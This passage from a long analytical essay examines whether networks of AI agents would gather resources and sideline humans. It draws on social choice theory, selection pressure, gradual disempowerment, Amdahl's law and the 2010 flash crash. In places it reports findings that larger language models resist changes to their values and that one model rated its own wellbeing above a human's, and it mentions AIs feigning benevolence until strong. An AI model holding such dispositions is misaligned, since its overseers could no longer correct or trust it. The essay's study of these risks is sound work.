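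This unanimity depends on how much the blocs fear each other's projects. Suppose each project is equally likely to get the new resources. A bloc gains 2 points from its first choice, 1 from its second and *x* from its third, while leaving things as they are is worth 0. The expected value of expansion is (2 + 1 + *x*)/3, which is positive if *x* is greater than −3. A bloc that thinks its last choice is worth less than −3 will vote against expanding the common supply, but it will still want resources of its own, if only to stop the others. Strong distrust may therefore lead the blocs to race for resources instead of voting unanimously for more, and the network as a whole may acquire resources either way.

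Similarly, humanity had no common goal in the twentieth century and fought two world wars, but its energy use still rose roughly tenfold.

*A World of Views* includes a common subgoal of this kind. Veitas and Weinbaum want a shared platform that lets all worldviews interact and maintains the conditions of abundance. In their plan, cooperation is voluntary except for supporting this platform. They also want society to invest any surplus in creating more options, which resembles the bias towards future choices that Gallow found in agents with random desires. They call this freedom, but having more options is also a large part of what people mean by power.

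### How a group acquires its own judgments

A network caught in a cycle may keep starting projects and abandoning them, so its members have a reason to adopt a procedure that produces a stable answer. They could vote on two projects and then put the winner against the third. If they begin with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they begin with B and C, the final winner is A, and if they begin with C and A, it is B. Whoever sets the order can choose the network's goal, even though every vote is fair. An AI moderator like the one Goertzel and Pitt suggested might have this power without anyone intending it.

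The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study the general problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a council of three must decide whether to let an AI system run the electricity grid. All three agree that they should do so if and only if the system is reliable and people can switch it off.

| Member | Is it reliable? | Can people switch it off? | Should it run the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
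| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. The council could restore consistency by voting only on the first two questions and accepting what follows from those answers, but it would then hand over the grid even though two of its three members oppose doing so. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives members equal weight and treats all propositions alike.

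They conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right, because the procedures that keep its judgments consistent can also make those judgments differ from what its members think. They do not argue that such groups must seek power, but Omohundro's argument applies to a group that keeps consistent goals over time. Such a group could also depend on people for every vote and still do what most of them oppose, in which case the dependence claim would be true but the value claim would be false.

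Veitas and Weinbaum recognize that institutions tend to preserve themselves after they have stopped being useful. They propose having only temporary institutions, with no lasting identity, that form when agents need them and then dissolve. If this worked, it would prevent a permanent group agent from forming. But they do not explain what would make an institution dissolve if it could keep its members by making it hard to leave.

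### Selection without a plan

Institutions that refuse to dissolve are an example of selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that gain power, deceive others and take over human roles. Selection requires only that systems vary, that later systems resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, so it can produce this result even if no one wants it.

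Suppose one in every hundred agents in a network spends its earnings on more computing power, so that its resources grow by 50 per cent a year. The other ninety-nine have other interests, and their resources grow by 20 per cent a year. If all start with equal shares, the acquisitive agents will control more than half of the network's resources after 21 years. The network as a whole would then appear to have become more acquisitive, although no agent's goals had changed.

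In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could harm people. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and trade increasingly with each other. Together they form a "production web" that grows very fast and that people no longer understand well enough to steer. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. A company that slowed down to prevent this would lose business to the others. Critch stresses that the process does not depend on any particular company, since another would replace one that withdrew.

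Veitas and Weinbaum answer that abundance will end the struggle for resources. Once technology satisfies a need, they argue, people's choices no longer affect their survival, so they choose according to other values. For example, clothes once served mainly to protect people from the weather, but now they also express character and social standing. Similarly, aesthetic and philosophical choices might come to guide a society with plenty of everything.

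This may be true of people, whose numbers grow slowly and whose needs are limited, but it is much less convincing for software, which can copy itself. A population of programs that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. It would use up any fixed supply of energy unless something limited the copying. Competition for social standing would also remain, since not everyone can have more of it than their neighbours.

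Veitas and Weinbaum also provide evidence against their own answer. In their account of evolution, variants of a successful design compete for resources even when the rest of the environment demands little. They observe that the Internet began as a network of roughly equal members and later developed a few huge hubs, including Google, Facebook and Amazon. They hope that digital currencies and peer-to-peer systems will break up such hubs, but the Internet's history suggests that an open network may produce new ones.

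### Rivals and vetoes

One reason for hope is that the parts of a network might keep each other in check. Goertzel expects open-source development to produce several AGIs that have to coordinate with one another, and he guesses that this is safer than having just one. Rivalry could prevent any single system from taking over, but rivals can still agree to take something from a third party, as the three blocs might agree to build power stations on land that belongs to none of them. Conflict between rivals can also harm third parties, even if no one wins.

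A network without a plan has a clearer advantage. Yudkowsky and his colleagues feared an AI that would pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending. A process of selection cannot do this, and its growth would leave visible signs, such as new data centres and power stations. People might have years to notice and respond. Shifting majorities could also help, because a coalition that harmed people might soon lose its majority. But individual systems within the network could have plans and hide them, and some harms would be permanent.

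People might keep a veto over major decisions. This would help against obviously dangerous proposals, but the people in the three blocs would have voted for expansion because it served their projects. They might approve every step and still lose influence, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. If only one bloc used its veto, it would fall behind the others, like the agents whose resources grew by only 20 per cent.

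A human veto over the whole network's growth would avoid this problem if it could be enforced, because no bloc would then gain by ignoring it. But Veitas and Weinbaum reject this kind of central control. They think a world government would be infeasible in such a fast-changing world, and that rigid control makes systems more fragile. They may be right about a government that tries to plan everything, but a few firm limits on copying and resources would leave much more room for experiment. Without those limits, a World of Views has no reliable defence against its most acquisitive members.

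### Preferences learned from many people

The three blocs cannot agree on a goal because their preferences differ. But many members of a real network might be copies of a few large language models, which might have similar preferences. One might expect a model to have no consistent preferences if it was trained on the writing of millions of people who disagree.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 outcomes and asked models to choose between pairs of them. They then tried to find a utility function for each model that would predict its choices. This worked better for larger and more capable models. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes would form a cycle, like the one among the blocs, fell below 1 per cent. Training on conflicting opinions had evidently not prevented these models from answering consistently.

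Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few of the people who wrote its training text would endorse either judgment. The more capable models were also less favourable to having their values changed, which resembles the drive to preserve goals that Omohundro described. But they were less inclined to prefer outcomes that would give them coercive power over others, so the results do not show that models generally seek power.

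Critics doubt that such choices reveal real preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how researchers ask the questions can considerably change models' apparent values. They also re-examined the comparison of lives from different countries, and found that most of the apparent bias disappeared when they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer instead of forcing it to choose. A person who had to choose which of two strangers to save might also show a slight pattern over hundreds of trials, without believing that one nationality was worth ten times as much as another.

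This criticism is strongest against the exchange rates between lives. It is weaker against the finding that larger models have fewer cycles, since random answers would produce many. But answering consistently is still far from pursuing a goal. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it had learned how a helpful assistant usually answers, yet do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranked highest. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models often chose the outcome with the highest predicted utility when answering more open questions, but these were still answers, not long-term plans.

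They also changed these preferences by training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. This gives some support to Goertzel and Pitt's hope of teaching public values to an AI, although a language model simulated the citizens.

If most of the agents in a network ran on a few models, their shared preferences could make the network much more coherent than human society. Weinbaum and Veitas would regard such a network as less intelligent, because their measure increases with differences between members as well as with agreement. But the network could act together more easily than the three blocs, and if its members shared a bad goal, fewer rivals could oppose them.

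## The objection that a fast network would work around slow humans

According to the bottleneck objection, a program that needs a person to read its work, answer a question or approve the next step may spend nearly all its time waiting. Whoever shortens the wait, by asking people less often or letting another program answer, gets more done than their rivals, who then have to do the same or lose business. If this continues long enough, people no longer take part in the network's work, even though nobody decided to remove them.

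The objection is strong because it holds even if most of what the Global Brain school believes is true. Even if the network arrives before any standalone superintelligence, starts out with human goals, and contains only machines that do what their owners ask, those owners would still have a reason to involve fewer people. Heylighen conceded that the network might come to need individual humans less, and Goertzel and Pitt expected AGIs to outgrow any system in which people played a large part. The owners' incentive to remove bottlenecks explains how this could happen.

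### The largest nodes

An early version of this objection came from within the global brain school, though it concerned connections more than speed. In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asks how large a global brain could grow if its largest parts were people. He wrote the undated paper for a workshop. Because it cites work from 2001, this was probably the First Global Brain Workshop, held in Brussels on 3–5 July 2001, where Judge, McLaren and colleagues (2001) presented *Simulating a Global Brain*.

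Hibbard defines the diameter of a network as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two members. If *N* members have *k* links each, the diameter is at least about log *N* / log *k*. Hibbard estimates that a person can know only about 200 others well, which gives a diameter of about 4.3 for eight billion people. Mammals' brains, from mice to whales, have a diameter of about 2.6, because larger brains have more connections per neuron. For humanity to match that, each person would need about 6,400 close contacts. A machine that could talk with everybody at once would put any two people within two steps of each other. Hibbard therefore concludes, in the slide *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, that the largest nodes "must be machines rather than humans".

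Hibbard expects these machines to have more influence than people over the network's values because of their size. This is less certain, since a telephone exchange is the largest node in its network but has no influence over what callers say. An intelligent server would have influence if it chose what to pass on and gave its own advice, which is what Hibbard has in mind. His remedy is to build machines that value human happiness and have no selfish values. He warns that companies and governments will have motives to build selfish ones, and in another slide, *Education Role for Global Brain Group*, he gives the group the job of educating the public to resist this. Hibbard's global brain therefore has the same Friendly AI problem as Goertzel's mindplex.

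*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, while a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. A collective is good at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. The Global Brain would be a collective superintelligence. But Bostrom also estimates that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons, so people would be extremely slow parts of any collective that included them.

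The summary illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the Internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. A collective may still do better because its members know different things, which is the advantage Heylighen relied on, but a fast system could also try many approaches one after another. Bostrom also observes, in a passage quoted by organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, that nothing in his definition implies that a society with more collective intelligence is better off, or even wiser.

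### Amdahl's law

The pressure to remove people follows from a formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl inspired in 1967. Suppose machines do a share *p* of a job and become *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a firm has a job that takes 100 hours, 20 of which are human judgment. If machines become 100 times faster, the other 80 hours shrink to 0.8 and the job takes 20.8 hours, a speedup of 4.8 times. Even infinitely fast machines could not raise the speedup above 5. But if the firm cuts human judgment to 2 hours and gives the same machines the other 98, the job takes about 3 hours, a speedup of about 34 times.

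| Machine speed | Hours with 20 of human judgment | Hours with 2 of human judgment | Advantage of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 60 | 51 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 28 | 11.8 | 2.4 times |
| 100 | 20.8 | 3.0 | 7 times |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 2.1 | 9.6 times |

A firm gains little by removing people when machines are only twice as fast, and it may reasonably keep them for safety. But when machines are 100 times faster, a rival that removes people finishes seven jobs in the time the careful firm takes to finish one. The temptation to remove people therefore grows as machines get faster, even if people do their part as well as ever.

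People can also benefit from this speedup. At the higher speed, human judgment takes up 96 per cent of the time, which makes it the scarcest part of the process. A person who used to get through one job every 100 hours now gets through nearly five, and might earn much more. But the higher their pay and the longer the wait for them, the more a firm saves by replacing them.

Whether speed or care matters more depends on how badly things go without humans. Suppose the careful firm never fails, while the faster firm ruins one job in a hundred. The faster firm still comes out ahead unless a ruined job costs more than about 85 successful ones earn. In customer service, failures can be frequent enough to matter. The payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of agents, but *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Klarna later brought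 people back for their empathy and the quality of their service. The calculation changes if the harm falls on outsiders, because a firm that doesn't pay for its failures has no reason to slow down to prevent them, so the law should make it pay.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes the most careful case that people will remain necessary. Liang divides a task into many small decisions, some of which are novel, meaning the AI cannot predict what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, check results and correct errors. If each of these kinds of work grows in proportion to the task, a task twice as long needs twice the human effort, however good the AI is. A better AI reduces the effort per decision but never eliminates it, unless the AI can handle the whole task alone.

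Liang admits that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. The effort per decision can become very small. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a person must check its work every 22 steps to keep at least an 80 per cent chance that each stretch is correct. At 99.9 per cent, the person can check every 223 steps. A task of 1,000 steps then needs four or five checks instead of about 45, and at 99.99 per cent it needs none. Liang's model leaves out an AI that pursues its own goals, since nobody would have to tell such a system what they wanted. The model therefore explains why a network that serves people must keep consulting them, but gives no reason to expect that it would continue to serve them.

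Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. At that rate it is a useful assistant to human reviewers, but if it caught nearly all the bugs, the company would have a strong reason to stop waiting for human review.

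### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from jobs to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues believe we underrate this second influence because we have never seen what happens without it.

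Most people can buy coffee because they earn money doing work that somebody needs. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If machines took over that work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies. A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes and tends to be less answerable to them. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that could use machines to collect its revenue, run its offices and put down revolts would lose most of these reasons to listen to its people.

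Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of them, which limited the harm it could do. If programs wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an ideology could spread among them even while it ruined the people who believed it.

Trouble in one system can also weaken the others. If wages disappeared, a government could tax the machines and support everyone, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could use their growing profits to lobby against limits on automation. None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone or seize power. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford to live.

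The weakest step is the inference that because the need for people helped create good institutions, those institutions would fail without it. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its democracy was already well established. Societies also support many people whose labour they do not need, such as the very old. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But no state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police, and most old people have younger relatives who work and vote.

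Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that any lone individual is already helpless against a society united against him, yet societies rarely unite to exploit law-abiding individuals. It sees no good reason to expect AIs to collude against humans, since Chinese and American systems would be unlikely to cooperate, and it expects checks and balances to last. This is a good answer to fears of a conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues describe competition, in which rivals can harm people without cooperating. The post argues more convincingly that cheap, widely available AI might give ordinary people machines of their own.

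### Working, stopping and benefiting

Being in the loop, being able to stop the network, and benefiting from it are three different things. Someone who labels violent pictures for an AI company is in the loop, because the company needs that work, but may have no control over the company and little share in its profits. An inspector can have the power to close a factory without doing any of its work. A child with a trust fund benefits from companies without working for them or controlling them.

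The bottleneck objection applies most directly to people in the loop. The other two positions matter more for safety and may slow the network less. Suppose machines do the whole 100-hour job in one hour, and an inspector spends two hours on one job in every fifty. Inspection then adds an average of 0.04 hours, or 4 per cent, to each job. Firms could accept that rule much more easily than one requiring 20 hours of human work on every job. But the inspector never sees the other forty-nine jobs, and if a machine chooses which one to inspect, the inspector has to trust its choice.

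### Comparative advantage

In economics, the principle of comparative advantage is a well-known reason to expect people to remain part of the network. Even if machines are better at every task, their advantage is larger in some tasks than in others, so both sides can gain if people do the work where that advantage is smallest. David Ricardo used this principle to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner makes everything with less labour.

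Suppose a machine can produce 10 designs or answer 100 letters in an hour, while a person can answer 5 letters in an hour or produce one design in 100 hours. If the person answers letters for an hour, the machine saves three minutes, enough to produce half a design. The person would have needed 50 hours for that half-design, so it makes sense to leave some letters to people.

But the same three minutes limit the person's wage, because nobody will pay more for five letters than the machine time would cost. If that time costs $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If people build many more machines and the price falls to $2, the limit is 10 cents. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so it makes some trade worthwhile but doesn't guarantee a living wage.

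If the machine uses one kilowatt, it can do an eight-hour day of the person's letters with 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A person's daily food contains nearly 3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and farmers need land and much more energy to produce it. If machines were plentiful and could profitably use the same land and energy, a person's work might not pay for that person's food.

Wages could stay high if machine time remained scarce, perhaps because chips or electricity ran short and machines had more valuable things to do. They could also stay high for work that people want from other people, such as live music or a nurse's company, provided that customers still had money. The decline might be hard to predict. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A plausible reason is that the remaining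 human tasks are valuable while there are enough of them, but become crowded as displaced workers compete for the last few.

Something similar happened to horses in the United States. The number of horses and mules there fell from over 25 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960, even though horses must still have had a comparative advantage over tractors in some work. The comparison with humans is imperfect, because people can own machines and vote, and horses could not.

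### Owners and lawmakers

People can be out of the loop and still benefit, which is the central point of *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. The essay accepts that human wages may end, but argues that the income from machines would go to the people who own them. Even if AIs earned wages, they could be copied so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition doesn't require machines to own anything, either. An owner could let AIs run a business without supervision and still collect the profits.

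This is the best reply to the claim that everyone would lose, but it is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. The poorer half of humanity holds about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, and the essay predicts that power would likewise become concentrated in a few people. Its author guesses that if AI were otherwise well aligned, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess comes from notes the author calls very rough, but the reasoning is sound. It is hard to see why a few dozen powerful people with honest and brilliant advisers would compete until they lost everything.

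The advisers might not be honest, though. The essay also argues the opposing view as strongly as it can, imagining a world with about twenty leading AI companies. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies that sell such AIs do well. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. The few who want the truth keep some of their investments, but they start fewer companies and control less of the economy every year. People still legally own their property, but machines increasingly use it for purposes that are worthless to its owners.

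Ownership also depends on courts and police. If machines staffed them, a title deed would protect its owner only as long as the machines enforced it. Lawmakers likewise depend on whoever carries out the law. The reply based on ownership and law therefore assumes that the machines reliably obey, which is what Friendly AI was meant to ensure.

### Goals instead of speed

Another reply is that people can supply the goals and leave the fast work to the machines. A customer who can't lay bricks can still order a house without slowing the builders down. Similarly, in the faster version of the 100-hour job, people could use their remaining two hours to describe what they want.

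However, many of the other eighteen hours may have gone into deciding what people wanted. Whoever builds the house must choose where to put the windows and which savings are worth a little more noise. In Liang's simulation, human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision when the AI can infer none of these preferences to 0.06 when it can infer 99 per cent. But the AI's guesses then determine nearly everything, so the network's goals would come from people only if those guesses were accurate and stayed accurate.

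Machines may also get better at choosing goals. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the best available model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This selection of moments favours the models. In 127 cases where the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. People still have better judgment, but it would be risky to rely on that continuing.

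A better reason for people to supply the goals is that they have to live with the results. A customer should have the last word on a house even if the architect has better taste. But this is a reason people ought to be in charge, and competition rewards firms for what sells. The reason won't affect what a network does until it is turned into law or ownership.

### Refusing to connect

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but ignore feedback that might slow the decline. He expects people to organize, governments to take different paths, and fear of advanced AI to change society before the AI arrives. Expectations can affect events in a similar way during a bank run, when customers who expect a bank to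 fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

He is right that people do not adopt every machine available. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 survey by the software company WalkMe in which 54 per cent of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand, and another 33 per cent had not used AI at all. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that it would be hard to coordinate because companies would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and because those who held back would lose to those who adopted AI.

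Refusal is most powerful while people are still a bottleneck. If human reviewers account for 20 of the 20.8 hours in a job, their strike stops almost everything. This strengthens their bargaining position but also gives their employer another reason to automate their work. Once a machine can replace them, the same strike may cost the employer very little. People who want lasting rights, such as a share in ownership or a legal veto, would therefore do better to bargain for them early.

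They would also have to act together, as people would to switch off Heylighen's network. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead.

A small group might still choose to live apart. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who are producing remarkable art with modern tools but have little influence over the states around them. But living apart would not protect anyone from competition for resources. A family that never used the network would still have to pay prices for farmland that the network's machines had bid up.

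## Electronic markets, where machines have already outpaced people

Machines already trade far faster than people in financial markets. Markets are also one of the best examples of the distributed intelligence that Heylighen had in mind. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how they pool knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin start to use less of it, even if they have never heard of the mine. The price combines what miners know about the supply with what users know about their own needs, without anyone having to collect all this knowledge in one place.

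Like the search engine's ranking, this supports the emergence claim only for a single task.

### From a decision to a trade

Suppose a pension fund manager fears a recession and decides to sell a million shares. In 1990 she would have phoned a broker, whose colleague on the exchange floor would have looked for buyers and judged how eager they were. Today she can give the order to an execution algorithm, with limits such as a minimum price. The algorithm splits the order into small pieces, and another program chooses where to send each one, since American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. The exchange's computer then matches each piece with the highest offer to buy or, if two offers are equal, the earlier one. That offer often comes from a high-frequency trading firm, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long.

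People therefore play little part in a trade after choosing the algorithm and its settings. The manager still sets the goal by deciding what to sell and why, and machines do the fast work. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that people handled most trades until the early 2000s, and that the move to electronic markets has lowered the overall cost of trading. This fits the bottleneck objection, because markets still depend on people to save, invest and start companies but hardly need them to carry out trades.

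### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. They then dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) presents an investigation by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), gives the main steps of the crash.

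At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm was set to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with algorithms based on price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

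High-frequency firms probably bought the first contracts but soon began reselling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading inflated the volume that an algorithm used to decide how much to sell. If machines trade an extra 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, an algorithm with a target of 9 per cent of volume sells about 900 more in the next, even though no new investor wants to buy. Standing offers to buy E-Minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

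The crash did not require any of the trading programs to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the market's detailed trading records, finds that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. *A new sociology of humans and machines* argues more generally that the collective results of networks of people and machines cannot be deduced from the behaviour of either alone.

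The crash also shows a weakness in the value claim. People set the goal and the algorithm followed its instructions, but those instructions left out the price, which the fund presumably cared about. A human broker might have slowed down as the price fell without being told. A network can therefore take its goals from people and still act against their wishes if it carries out incomplete instructions faster than they can correct them.

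At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, applying a rule that people had set in advance. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, including 6 points in the last five thousandths of a second, according to a letter on the SEC website from CME Group, the exchange's owner. Only a machine could have applied the rule in time. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered, although the fund's algorithm was still selling.

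Individual shares then ran into trouble. Falling prices set off automatic pauses in many firms' own trading systems, and their staff had to decide whether to continue. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it. Many firms withdrew. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could handle only some of their usual shares. So few serious offers remained that some orders were filled at token prices, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

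Bringing people back in made matters worse at first, because the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while orders to sell kept arriving. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together. People were also a poor backup because they could no longer handle the volume of trading that machines had made normal.

By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels. After the market closed, the exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. This was possible because a trade is largely an entry in a record. Most of the harms that Critch and Hendrycks fear from competing machines, such as the loss of farmland or drinking water, would be much harder to reverse.

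### Price moves too fast for people

Physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues looked for smaller crashes that people might have missed. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) describes how they searched share prices from several exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about a dozen every trading day, and crashes and upward spikes were about equally common. In a later version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they argue that markets enter an "all-machine phase" at very short timescales.

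Some of these events lasted long enough for an alert person to react, which takes about a second. But as Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern of sizes changed at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate. The researchers conclude that machines alone determine prices below these durations.

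Their explanation is a model in which *N* traders look at the last *m* price movements and choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies. Very fast programs have time to consider only a little information, so *m* is small and they have few strategies to choose from. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so among 1,000 traders many must use the same one and will buy or sell together. The typical price swing then grows in proportion to *N*. When strategies greatly outnumber traders, it grows only with the square root of *N*, so four times as many traders merely double it. In this model, people steady the market because they bring more variety, which is also what Heylighen thought made a Global Brain intelligent.

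However, a very fast fall does not require a crowd of machines, because one person's large order can use up ten successive small offers in a few milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between these explanations may require data on who made the trades. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, find that liquidity, the supply of offers to trade, plays the dominant role in these events, which is compatible with either explanation. There is therefore good evidence that people cannot intervene during such a move, but weaker evidence that machines cause it.

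### Races for a few millionths of a second

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill study a more routine effect of trading speed. When index futures jump in Chicago, some offers to sell shares in London become too cheap. The firms that posted them try to cancel, while others race to buy first. Ordinary market data leave out the failed attempts, so Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for shares in the FTSE 350 index. There were 2.2 billion over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

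They found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 per cent of them.

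The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. They also estimate that races cost other traders about half a basis point, or £5 for every £100,000 traded. That is a small cost for most investors, but the races are of little use to them because the news that starts a race is already public.

The contest exists because exchanges process orders one at a time and, at any given price, fill the earliest first. This made sense on a trading floor, where nobody could tell which of two traders had shouted a millionth of a second earlier, but a computer applies the rule even to differences that small. An exchange could instead collect orders for a fraction of a second and execute them together at one price, so that being slightly faster would usually bring no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate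 that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. Regulators have not agreed whether to require such a change.

This is better evidence for human control than for the value claim. People can change what the market rewards, but until they do, a few firms profit from a rule that people wrote for each other and might not choose for machines.

### Slowing the market to human speed

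After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses like its own, with uniform price limits across markets. The SEC and the exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. They also considered price bands, which let trading continue within set limits, and American exchanges introduced these in 2013.

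A kill switch is more selective, because it cancels one firm's orders and blocks new ones. The need for it became obvious in 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm's staff had the authority all along to stop the program, but they did not work out quickly enough what to stop.

South Korea had an unusual number of trading halts in 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for Kospi on sharp fall* describes the exchange's "sidecar", which suspends program trading for five minutes after index futures have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute. Ordinary share trading continues. If the main share index, the Kospi, stays down 8 per cent for a minute, a circuit breaker halts all trading for 20 minutes. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) reports that traders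 can cancel orders during the halt but not enter new ones, and that an auction is held before normal trading resumes.

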